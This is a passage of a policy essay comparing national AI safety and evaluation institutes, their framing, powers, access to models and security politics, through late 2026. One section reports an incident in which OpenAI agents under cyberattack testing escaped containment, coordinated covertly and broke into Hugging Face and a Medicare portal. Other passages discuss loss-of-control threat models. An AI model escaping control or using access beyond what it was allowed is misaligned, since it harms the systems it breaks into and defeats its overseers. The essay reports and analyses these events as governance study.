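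| Canada | Economic | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development | Fake content, bias, cyberattacks, loss of control | None | Funded research, joint tests |
| India | Economic and public services | January 2025 | Electronics and Information Technology | Bias, privacy, deepfakes | None | Tools from partner projects |
| France | Mixed | January 2025 | Security secretariat and economy ministry | National security, unreliable models | None | Joint tests, roadmap |
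| China | Mixed | February 2025 (association); 2023 (chatbot filing) | Unclear; the internet regulator runs the filing system | Misuse and catastrophe; political content in filings | None; filing is compulsory | Proposals, lists of registered services |

No plan was dominated by threat or strategic-competition framing, so the table can properly test only the predictions about economic framing. The six countries with economic plans match those predictions on department and powers. But the United States, whose plan was mixed, also chose an economic ministry and gave its institute no powers, and the EU chose a digital department. Eight of the ten governments made much the same choice of department, so differences between their plans can hardly explain that choice.

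Other predictions based on framing are less accurate. Economic framing should lead to late testing, yet Britain came first and Japan third. It should also lead officials to look for bias and unreliable answers, which describes Japan and India fairly well, but British, Korean and Canadian officials also study loss of control. The EU contradicts the predictions most clearly. Its 2018 plan contained very little threat framing, yet its AI Office can recall a model, a power that only threat framing predicts. The American practice of publishing the weaknesses of Chinese models is the best match for strategic competition.

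### Imitation through summits

If governments copied one another, their institutes should appear in batches around international meetings and resemble the first one, even where their plans differ. Framing doesn't predict either pattern. The institutes were founded at about the same time, even though the gap between a country's first AI plan and its evaluation body ranged from under five years in Singapore and South Korea to almost eight in Canada.

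The summit after Bletchley (November 2023) was held in Seoul, where leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed on May 21, 2024 to the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The countries were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They praised the work of creating or expanding state-backed institutes and declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network". Possible next steps included sharing information about models, monitoring incidents and writing tests together, but none of these steps was mandatory.

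A UK government press release described the other countries' institutions as "similar to the UK's AI Safety Institute". Carnegie Endowment (2024) reports that people had begun to call their spread the "Bletchley effect".

Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, launched the network at Seoul, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), and its members first met in San Francisco that November. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) notes that Kenya had joined without signing at Seoul, while Germany and Italy took part only through the EU. The United States was the first chair, and its Department of Commerce had an economic reason for cooperating on safety. It hoped the network would help to "avoid a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation".

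Eight of the ten governments in the table founded or announced their body in the month of a summit or the network's first meeting, or in the month before. The exceptions are the EU, which had been designing its office since 2021, and Japan, which had led the G7's talks on AI in 2023. This is good evidence that summits affected when governments acted, but weaker evidence that summits affected whether they acted at all, since ministers like to save announcements for an international audience.

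Australia is a more persuasive example. It signed at Seoul and joined the network, but had been a member for a year before it promised its own institute. It announced the institute on November 25, 2025, with A$29.9 million, according to the website hey.paris. It also chose the name "AI Safety Institute" nine months after Britain had dropped the word "safety".

Some governments adopted the name of a safety institute but relied largely on existing organisations. Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre. The think tank CFG dates a French AI Evaluation Center, run by Inria and LNE, to July 2024, six months before both joined INESIA.

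Governments may, however, have created similar institutes without copying one another. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026), a study of the public lists that governments keep of their own AI systems, warns that similarities can also arise when officials face similar problems or draw on the same small vocabulary. Similar problems could explain the institutes too, since every government faced the same new models in 2023.

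The network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science when members met in San Diego in December 2025, with Britain as coordinator (UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). The ten members stayed the same. *Position* (2026) places this kind of change in a wider pattern that includes the summits' shift from "Safety" at Bletchley to "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in Delhi, but holds that each shift had an independent cause. Imitation also explains the renamings poorly, because the Canadian and Singaporean institutes still had "safety" in their names in July 2026.

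Members also describe the network differently. The British announcement was about public trust, adoption and jobs. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the United States aims, among other things, to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Yet the two governments had agreed on the same list of testing practices, so at this technical level their different framings led to the same result.

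In July 2026 the British and American institutes published their joint study of Kimi K3, and the network completed its first guide for outside evaluators. The guide covers how to choose benchmarks, keep results comparable and draw out a model's full abilities, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that the network's coordinating role is "increasingly nominal", partly because the United States withdrew from joint testing, but that claim now looks too strong.

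### Where the frontier developers are

A government with a leading AI company in its country can more easily test models before release, but it also has a reason to spare that company strict rules. A government without one can test only the models that foreign companies offer, but it can regulate those companies with little harm to its own industry. Framing would not explain such a difference between countries with similar plans.

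During its dispute with Washington in autumn 2026, the British institute lost and regained access to new American models as White House decisions changed, which supports access as part of the explanation. Muncaster (2026) reports in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that by October 12 the institute was testing models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Neither Britain's plan nor the institute's remit had changed in those weeks.

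Governments may find it easier to impose duties on AI developers when they have few leading ones of their own, but many such governments still choose not to. The United States has most of the leading developers and no compulsory testing, while the EU has few and the strongest powers. South Korea set a threshold that its own companies' models are far from reaching. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules in 2023 partly to protect developers such as Mistral. But Japan, Singapore, India and Canada also have no developer on the scale of OpenAI, and none of them imposes duties on frontier models. China has several leading developers and requires them to test their chatbots and file them with regulators.

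### State capacity and legal tradition

Officials may extend the institutions they already have. If so, a government with strong product regulators would regulate AI as a product, and one with few experts of its own would rely on universities, whether its AI plan emphasized economic growth or security.

The EU, China and India all fit this explanation. Guo and Zhang's study of official texts, which supports it, also measured which terms were connected to other well-connected terms, as a sign of how each government puts policy into practice. In the EU texts, these terms were "conformity assessment" and "notified body", an organisation that checks products before sale. In the Chinese texts, they were "generated content" and "labelling". Both pairs describe rules that officials wrote.

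Guo and Zhang take the leading American terms, "education", "employment" and "finance", as evidence that the United States manages risk sector by sector. But the American institute tests models for help with cyberattacks and weapons, which no regulator of schools or banks does. Institutional habit therefore explains European product law and Chinese content rules better than it explains the American institute. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts may differ from what officials do, and that their documents cover only 2023 to 2025.

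National wealth explains little about budgets. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues listed €46.5 million in start-up funding for the EU's office and $10 million for the American institute, although the American economy is larger. Legal tradition also can't explain why Japan and South Korea, two rich countries with written legal codes, passed such different laws. Who drafted the laws is a more convincing explanation.

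### The break-in at Hugging Face

If sudden events shape these institutions, countries with quite different plans should make changes soon after an event to address the risk it exposed. The break-in of July 2026 is a useful test because every government learned of it at about the same time.

During an OpenAI test of how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks, the agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Muncaster (2026) reports in *OpenAI* that the agents had coordinated on unauthorised message boards and that OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" in August. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack.

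*White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (Revell, 2026) reports that the White House was monitoring the incident by July 23. In the following months, the White House obtained voluntary commitments from American companies, EU officials questioned developers, Chinese officials revised their guidance, and British ministers proposed amending a cyber bill.

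All four responses deal at least partly with AI systems acting outside human control, so their subject fits the event. But the event reached every government, so it cannot by itself explain why their responses differed. Each government used the tools it already had, which supports the explanation from institutional habit. By early December, none of the ten had given its evaluation body new legal powers in response.

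Some changes credited to the break-in began earlier. The EU had set the starting date for its enforcement powers two years before. In March 2026 the British minister Kanishka Narayan had already told Parliament that many experts took the possible loss of control over AI seriously, and had pointed to the institute's research (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). Hugging Face was also not the only victim. Muncaster mentions an OpenAI agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal, an intrusion that took months to come to light, so even the British measures of October cannot be traced to one incident.

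### Which came first?

If framing shapes institutions, officials should change their language first. The country histories contain seven changes with dates clear enough to check.

| Case | Change in framing | Change in the body or rules | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2023 | Threat language in speeches from May | New institute in November | Framing first, though not in the national plan |
| Britain, 2025 | Growth plan in January, security name in February | Tests mostly the same | Framing changed, the work hardly did |
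| United States, 2025 | Plan turned to strategic competition in July | New name and tasks in June | Body first, by a month |
| United States, 2026 | Threat language in the June order | Testing scheme led by the NSA, in the same order | Together, after Mythos |
| EU, 2024 to 2026 | Turn to competitiveness from September 2024 | High-risk duties delayed in July 2026; AI Office's powers unchanged | Framing first for the delayed duties |
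| Singapore, 2024 to 2026 | Little change | Tests moved from conversations to agents | Body changed without framing |
| Canada, 2026 | Much more security language in autumn | Same name, department and powers | Framing changed without the body, so far |

New language clearly came before a substantial change in only two of the seven cases, and both have another plausible explanation. Britain founded its institute after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had appeared, and the EU delayed duties for which the technical standards were not ready. In the American case of 2025, Howard Lutnick gave the institute its new tasks one month before the plan was published. This is weaker evidence against framing than it seems, because officials were already preparing the plan. But a new president had already taken office, which probably led to both the plan and the new tasks.

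Rivalry between states could also be a common cause of both the framing and the institutions. *Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety* (Reddy, 2026) attributes governments' preference for speed largely to "creative insecurity", the political scientist Mark Taylor's term for a situation in which leaders fear foreign rivals more than conflict at home, and so accept the costs of supporting new technology. A government in that position might write a plan about winning and also avoid burdening its developers, even if the plan had no influence on its policy. Reddy cites a verdict that every major power chose innovation over safety in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the duties the EU began to apply to frontier models that August.

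### When an institute changes how ministers speak

An institute can also influence how its minister describes AI. If the institute measures something alarming and tells the minister, the minister may begin to describe AI as a threat. A researcher who later compares the minister's speeches with the institute's work will find that they match, and may wrongly conclude that the speeches shaped the work.

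If causation ran in reverse, from the institute to the minister, the institute's finding should come before the speech and the minister should repeat its content. Andy Burnham's warning of November 30, 2026 meets both conditions. He spoke a day after the institute's directors wrote to him, and he used much of their argument. Narayan's answer in March also fits, although a member of parliament had raised the subject first. Even the letter is not conclusive, because a prime minister who already wanted to act could have asked for it.

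Something similar may have happened when Britain renamed the institute in 2025, because the security label described tests that officials were already running.

Reverse causation probably requires an institute with good access and a government that listens to it. In the United States, CAISI's findings had little influence when the Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models offline. In Canada, security language increased in 2026 although the country's institute had published no measurements comparable to Britain's. Canadian ministers could have drawn on British findings instead, in which case the effect would cross borders and be harder to detect.

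### Why ten countries cannot give a statistical answer

If a researcher recorded framing and the four rival explanations as present or absent in each country, the five factors could combine in 2⁵ = 32 ways. Ten countries can cover at most ten of these combinations, so the researcher could not statistically estimate outcomes for the other 22 without strong assumptions.

Small numbers also make patterns appear by chance. In the table, only the EU and China have compulsory powers tied to testing, and both had mixed plans. Four of the ten plans were mixed. If powers had fallen on two countries at random, the chance that both would come from those four is

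(4/10) × (3/9) ≈ 0.13

or about one in eight. Adding South Korea, on the ground that its ministry can inspect companies, makes three countries with powers, two of them with mixed plans. Chance alone would produce a pattern at least that strong one time in three. The decision about one country therefore changes the result a great deal.

Even these figures are too favourable, because they treat the ten as independent. Eight of them belong to the international network, and France is bound by EU law. For an average of *n* cases that all resemble one another to the same degree *r*, where 0 means no connection and 1 means identical, the number of independent cases that would carry as much information is

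*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If the correlation between cases is *r* = 0.5, ten cases provide about as much information as 1.8 independent ones. Nobody has measured *r* for these governments, but it is certainly not zero.

Adding more countries to the comparison would help only slowly. Another 30 national plans were in preparation when Faveri and Bhasin collected theirs, but most governments with a plan have no evaluation body. Faveri and Bhasin also note that there is no settled method for measuring how far policies converge. The World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, may offer a better test. Its 29 founding members signed the agreement on July 16, 2026, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). If imitation is strong, some members should adopt rules like China's filing system, whatever their own plans contain.

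### What interviews and archives could add

No published study has tested whether the framing of national AI plans predicts which department houses the evaluation bodies that followed, which risks they cover, what powers they have or what they publish. Guo and Zhang come closest, but they compare only three governments and do not follow them over time. Araujo and colleagues expressly did not address why the institutes emerged. *The politics of AI governance*, a research project at Cambridge's Bennett School, examines why AI policies differ and how they spread between countries, but it has not yet published results.

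The most suitable method is process tracing, which means reconstructing one country's decisions step by step and looking for the evidence we would expect if each explanation were true. Sheehan's work on the Chinese rules is a good model. For Japan, a researcher could compare early drafts of the institute's remit with the British institute's remit. Copied passages would support imitation as an explanation, while references to the national strategy would support framing. For South Korea, the notes of the committee that merged 19 bills would be useful.

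Some evidence could rule out an explanation. If British officials had decided on a permanent testing body before ministers began speaking of existential threats in May 2023, those speeches could not have caused the decision. Other evidence could nearly prove an explanation, such as a memo in which officials recommended an institute because the country would otherwise have nothing to announce at a summit.

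Public documents are not enough to establish what changed when Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, because their accounts conflict. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, presented the new name as continuity. *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* (Kore and Dhawan) describes a pivot to narrower priorities, noting that the institute replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" in its public material and removed mentions of "unequal outcomes". The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) records a broader mandate. The staff who planned the tests before and after the change could say which projects they stopped, started or only relabelled.

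In interviews, officials forget the order of events and may exaggerate the influence of a plan they wrote. Researchers can check their accounts against emails and drafts where freedom of information laws allow it. Britain normally opens government papers after about 20 years, so most papers on the founding of its safety institute will stay closed until the early 2040s.

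## Does security framing strengthen or weaken safety institutions?

Ministers and directors have to keep justifying evaluation institutes to treasuries, parliaments and the companies whose models the institutes test. Some do this by pointing to foreign rivals or terrorists. Critics think such language will harm the institutes more than it helps them, while defenders think it is the best way to get the institutes taken seriously.

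Critics and defenders of security framing often mean different things by it. Most critics object to framing AI as a strategic competition, while most defenders are thinking of threats such as cyberattacks. Governments tend to use both framings at once, so each side still has to explain what happens when the two framings conflict.

### Race language as an argument against rules

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, warned that either the narrative of an AI race or an actual race could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. The narrative can do harm even if nobody is racing, because an official who believes it may see a safety test as a delay that helps the enemy.

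Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's later co-authors, collects examples of companies using the race story. In 2024, California legislators considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". A year later, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its suggestions for the American AI Action Plan, and invoked China in support of every policy it wanted.

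These examples are good evidence that companies use race language, but weaker evidence that it works. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but he said this was because the bill singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people used them. People have also used race language to support restrictions on companies. Biden's officials used it to justify export controls on chips. Anthropic wants stricter controls so that China falls behind, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology.

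Critics of race language disagree about whether the race exists. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that it is in important respects a fiction, promoted almost entirely in the West, and that the real race is among companies that are mostly American. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* is just as critical of race language, but says Chinese leaders also treat AI as a zero-sum contest, and quotes Xi Jinping telling officials in 2018 to occupy "the high ground" in critical AI technologies.

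Both can be right if they mean different races. China's leaders clearly want to lead the AI industry and depend less on foreign technology. There is much less sign of a national project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Transformer points out that the AI Plus initiative doesn't mention superintelligence, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China does not yet seem determined to race towards it.

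Such language can also affect debate in the other country. At a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant said that the opening line of the American plan, about a race for "global dominance", made it hard for people in China to argue for safeguards. This is only one person's remark, but it describes a plausible way that presenting AI development as a race could help cause one.

### Would a lead be worth the rules it cost?

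*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri, examines most closely whether security framing strengthens or weakens safety institutions. It uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that a country should put off safety rules until it has won the AI race. This makes sense only if a short burst of speed produces a lasting lead, the rules slow developers enough to matter, and being first adds more to national security than hasty releases take away. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that the contest with China isn't worth running in any case.

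A lasting American lead over China in AI is doubtful. On a website where users compare chatbots, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI and attracted far more private investment. In July 2026 the American evaluation body, CAISI, judged a new Chinese model to be about as capable overall as an OpenAI model released six months earlier.

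A short lead is most valuable if AI systems begin to build better AI systems very quickly, which is also when skipping safety tests is most dangerous. A defender of racing could argue that six months might then be enough, because a small lead could become permanent. But Rendall and colleagues point out that such rapid progress could also leave humans unable to control what they had built.

Some safety rules would delay AI developers more than others. A 30-day review before release would use up a sixth of a six-month lead if all other work stopped, and a 90-day review would use up half. A developer could continue its research and use the model internally during the review, so it would lose less than that. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a review of environmental rules that found generally small effects on competitiveness, although AI developers may respond differently from factories.

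The critics' own argument, stated in full, goes roughly like this:

1. Officials who see AI as a race count each safeguard as time lost to a rival.
2. They therefore remove or reject safeguards that they would otherwise have accepted.
3. Without safeguards such as reporting duties and guaranteed access, an evaluation body cannot do its work properly.
4. Race framing therefore weakens evaluation bodies.

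Good evidence supports the first premise. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The third premise is plausible, since the British institute lost access to new models in September 2026 and had no legal way to get it back.

The second premise needs more evidence, because it is about what officials would have done without the race. Trump ended the American reporting duty in January 2025, but his party had already promised to do so, arguing that it hindered innovation. Japan, Singapore and India impose no such duties on developers either, though their plans contain little about rivals. In June 2026 Trump approved tests before release while his race-based plan was still in force, although critics can fairly object that he kept them short and voluntary.

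### Does an arms race lower the standard of safety?

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, compare AI with nuclear power and argue that race language also changes what people accept as safe. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, developed early methods for analysing the risks of nuclear plants. He believed that experts should estimate the risk and a democratic society should decide how much to accept. He proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people already accept in everyday life.

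Engineers turn such limits into targets for equipment. On one common scale, a protective system at the lowest level may fail up to 1,000 of every 10,000 times it is needed, and a system at the highest level at most once.

By comparison, safeguards on AI agents held in only about 40 percent of the English tests run by the international network of institutes, a rate of about 6,000 failures in 10,000. This gives only a rough idea of the gap, because the testers chose situations likely to cause trouble.

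Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies and some safety groups of "safety revisionism", or the use of established engineering terms in a looser sense. A safety case is normally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation regulators approve a specific aircraft design against specific requirements, and no test could certify vehicles in general. A general test of a language model likewise can't establish that the model is fit to select military targets, but a buyer who sees the words "safety case" may think it does. Khlaaf and Myers West make a similar complaint about the British institute's evaluations.

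Defenders can reply that the institutes' tests have a different purpose. An institute that tests whether a model could help someone attack a power station is not certifying the model to run one. Khlaaf and Myers West themselves accept that combining these tests with traditional safety methods can be useful. The danger is that officials will treat one kind of test as a substitute for the other.

Their history also complicates the claim that an arms race lowers standards, because American engineers and regulators developed strict nuclear limits during one with the Soviet Union. The difference, they argue, is that elected representatives and regulators helped set the nuclear limits, whereas AI companies now largely set their own. This is a strong objection to letting companies decide, but a government could use security framing and still take that decision away from them.

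### What defenders expect security framing to bring

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that the best way to deal with AI is to treat it as a national security problem. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang then headed Scale AI, a company with Pentagon contracts. They see three threats to national security: rival states, terrorists and AI systems that escape human control. If one state lost control of its AI, they argue, every other state would be in danger. A government therefore has a selfish reason to want its rivals' models to be safe.

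Part of their strategy resembles the control of nuclear materials. Governments would track advanced chips, protect models from theft and encourage companies to detect dangerous requests, much as firms that make DNA to order can screen for known pathogens. An institute that tests whether safeguards work would fit easily into such a system.

Hendrycks and colleagues' plan for rival states is riskier. If one country seemed close to dominance through AI, others would threaten to sabotage its project, by anything from spoiling a model's training to attacking a data centre. Knowing this, each country would hold back. This might not stay peaceful, because, as Rendall and colleagues argue, governments can't count AI abilities as they count missiles and could easily misjudge who is ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues want more openness about data centres and clear warnings before any escalation. Shared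 test results might also help, but only if rivals believed them.

"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper that Alexandr Wang co-wrote, warns that "A race for AI-enabled dominance endangers all states". Yet in January of that year, Transformer reports, Wang had placed a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". People who take the dangers of AI seriously can still use race language when they want something from a government.

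Their reason may be that it works. Samm Sacks, a specialist on China at the think tank New America, described an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." Sacks was criticising the practice, but an institute short of money could take it as advice. The defenders' argument then runs as follows:

1. Officials who present testing as a security matter can get more money, secret expertise and access for the body that does it.
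2. A body with these resources finds dangers that others would miss.
3. Companies or governments act on its findings.
4. Security framing therefore makes people safer.

The first premise is only partly true. It is well supported on expertise, since security officials advised the British taskforce from the start and CAISI's staff can work in classified settings. The American record on money is poor. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but ABC News reports that the American evaluation body receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The Pentagon's 2024 request was 180 times the American body's annual funding. Security language evidently brought in money, but very little of it went to civilian model testing.

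Safety testers' access to AI models has improved in some cases and worsened in others, for related reasons. CAISI gained the cooperation of three more developers in May 2026, but four months later the White House cited security when it tried to keep new models from British testers.

Bipartisan support exists but is narrow. A Republican senator and a Democratic congressman both objected in 2026 when CAISI withheld findings, but both based their arguments on its work on Chinese models. That agreement may not extend to examining American models.

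Some evidence supports the second and third premises. In 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. CAISI, the American body, had already dropped "safety" from its name by then. However, one quick and willing repair is weak evidence about what would happen if a finding threatened a profitable release.

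### Missing harms and secret results

Critics also worry that security officials overlook present harms. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that attention and resources increasingly go to hypothetical future systems, while people already suffer from surveillance and automated weapons. It objects that governments create taskforces on frontier AI but still rely on inadequate laws to protect workers and limit algorithmic surveillance.

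The British institute dropped bias from its stated subjects when it changed its name in 2025. Defenders of the change can answer that a small team of experts on weapons and cyberattacks is badly suited to investigating whether an employer's software rejects older applicants, and that equality regulators know more about it. This is a good reply if those regulators have the staff and technical skill to do the work, but otherwise the division of labour leaves such cases without a capable investigator.

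A government has good reason to withhold the details of a new cyberattack, but much less reason to hide who chooses the tests or what happens when a model does badly on them. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that company secrecy and military classification reinforce each other. The company keeps details of its product secret and the armed forces keep secret how they use it, so an outsider may be unable to check either.

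ABC News reported in November 2026 that the White House had recently asked officials at the American evaluation body to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that the administration might alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others hoped that being closer to the president would give the body more prominence, and perhaps more money. Both could happen, since a president who reads an institute's reports has more reason to care what they say. The same article describes how American road safety officials publish crash test results, so the public can judge cars for itself. The evaluation body has published far less about American models. ABC News reported that the body had stopped publishing its research in June, although it later released some studies of Chinese models.

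### Is economic framing any safer?

British, Canadian and Singaporean ministers have defended testing by arguing that it builds trust and so increases the use of AI. This argument gives a finance ministry a reason to pay for safety even when nobody has threatened the country.

The premise that tests increase use is uncertain. A company might adopt AI because it is cheap, whether or not anyone has tested it, and customers might distrust a product even after it passes. A government could check by comparing sales of certified and uncertified products, preferably from companies that were equally likely to succeed before certification. Singapore's accreditation scheme and Canada's promised certificate could eventually provide such data.

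Even if tests increase sales, customers will mostly pay for tests of faults that hurt them. A bank wants to know whether its new assistant will send one client's records to another. It has much less reason to pay for research on whether the underlying model could help a stranger make a pathogen, because the bank would bear only a tiny part of the harm. Economists call this kind of cost to others an externality, and it is a common economic reason for governments to fund tests or require them. An economic plan can therefore support strict rules, although ministers who want quick growth may be reluctant to draw that conclusion.

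Economic framing can also justify delay. The EU postponed its AI rules on hiring and lending while it tried to become more competitive, and South Korea put off fines to give companies time to adjust. These decisions mostly affected protection against unfair treatment, which critics also accuse security officials of neglecting. A worker treated unfairly by an algorithm could lose out under either framing.

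Ministers can use either strategic competition or economic growth as an excuse not to regulate developers, by saying that a rule would help China or eliminate jobs. Framing AI as a threat gives them less of an excuse because the danger comes from the models themselves, but it can lead officials to keep more secrets.

### What would settle the dispute?

Both sides make predictions that researchers could check without knowing what officials privately believe.

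| Observation | Would support critics | Would support defenders | Situation in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases | Governments restrict models whatever the tests find | A bad result leads a company to delay or repair a model | At least one repair; no clear case of a delay caused by a test |
| Money | New security funds go mainly to the armed forces and spies | The evaluation body's own budget rises | Little for the American body; new British money shared with cyber defence |
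| Publication | Officials publish rivals' faults and hide domestic ones | Officials publish both and withhold only dangerous details | The United States is closer to the first, Britain to the second |
| Duties | Officials drop a duty because of a rival, with no change of government | Officials add a binding duty because of a threat | No clear case of a lasting duty on frontier developers |

The question about releases matters most, because a government can fund excellent tests and then ignore them. The closest case so far came in June 2026. The White House asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners, according to CNN's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that officials were approving customers one by one over security concerns.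 OpenAI complied, but argued that keeping such tools from people who defend computer networks would leave important services more exposed.

The White House's request restricted the release of GPT 5.6, but it is unclear whether an evaluation led to the request. NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026) reports that officials considered the model about as capable as the Anthropic models that the Commerce Department had already forced offline. They could have based that judgment on a formal test, OpenAI's own results or conversations with its staff. In the Anthropic case, CAISI appears to have tested a model shortly before the decision, but the test seems to have had little influence on it.

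To use GPT-5.6 as evidence for the defenders, a researcher would need to know what officials measured, what result worried them and whether a better result would have changed their minds. The rules for later reviews would also help, but the White House had still not published its testing framework in September. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for information and reached an agreement with the government that month. The administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.
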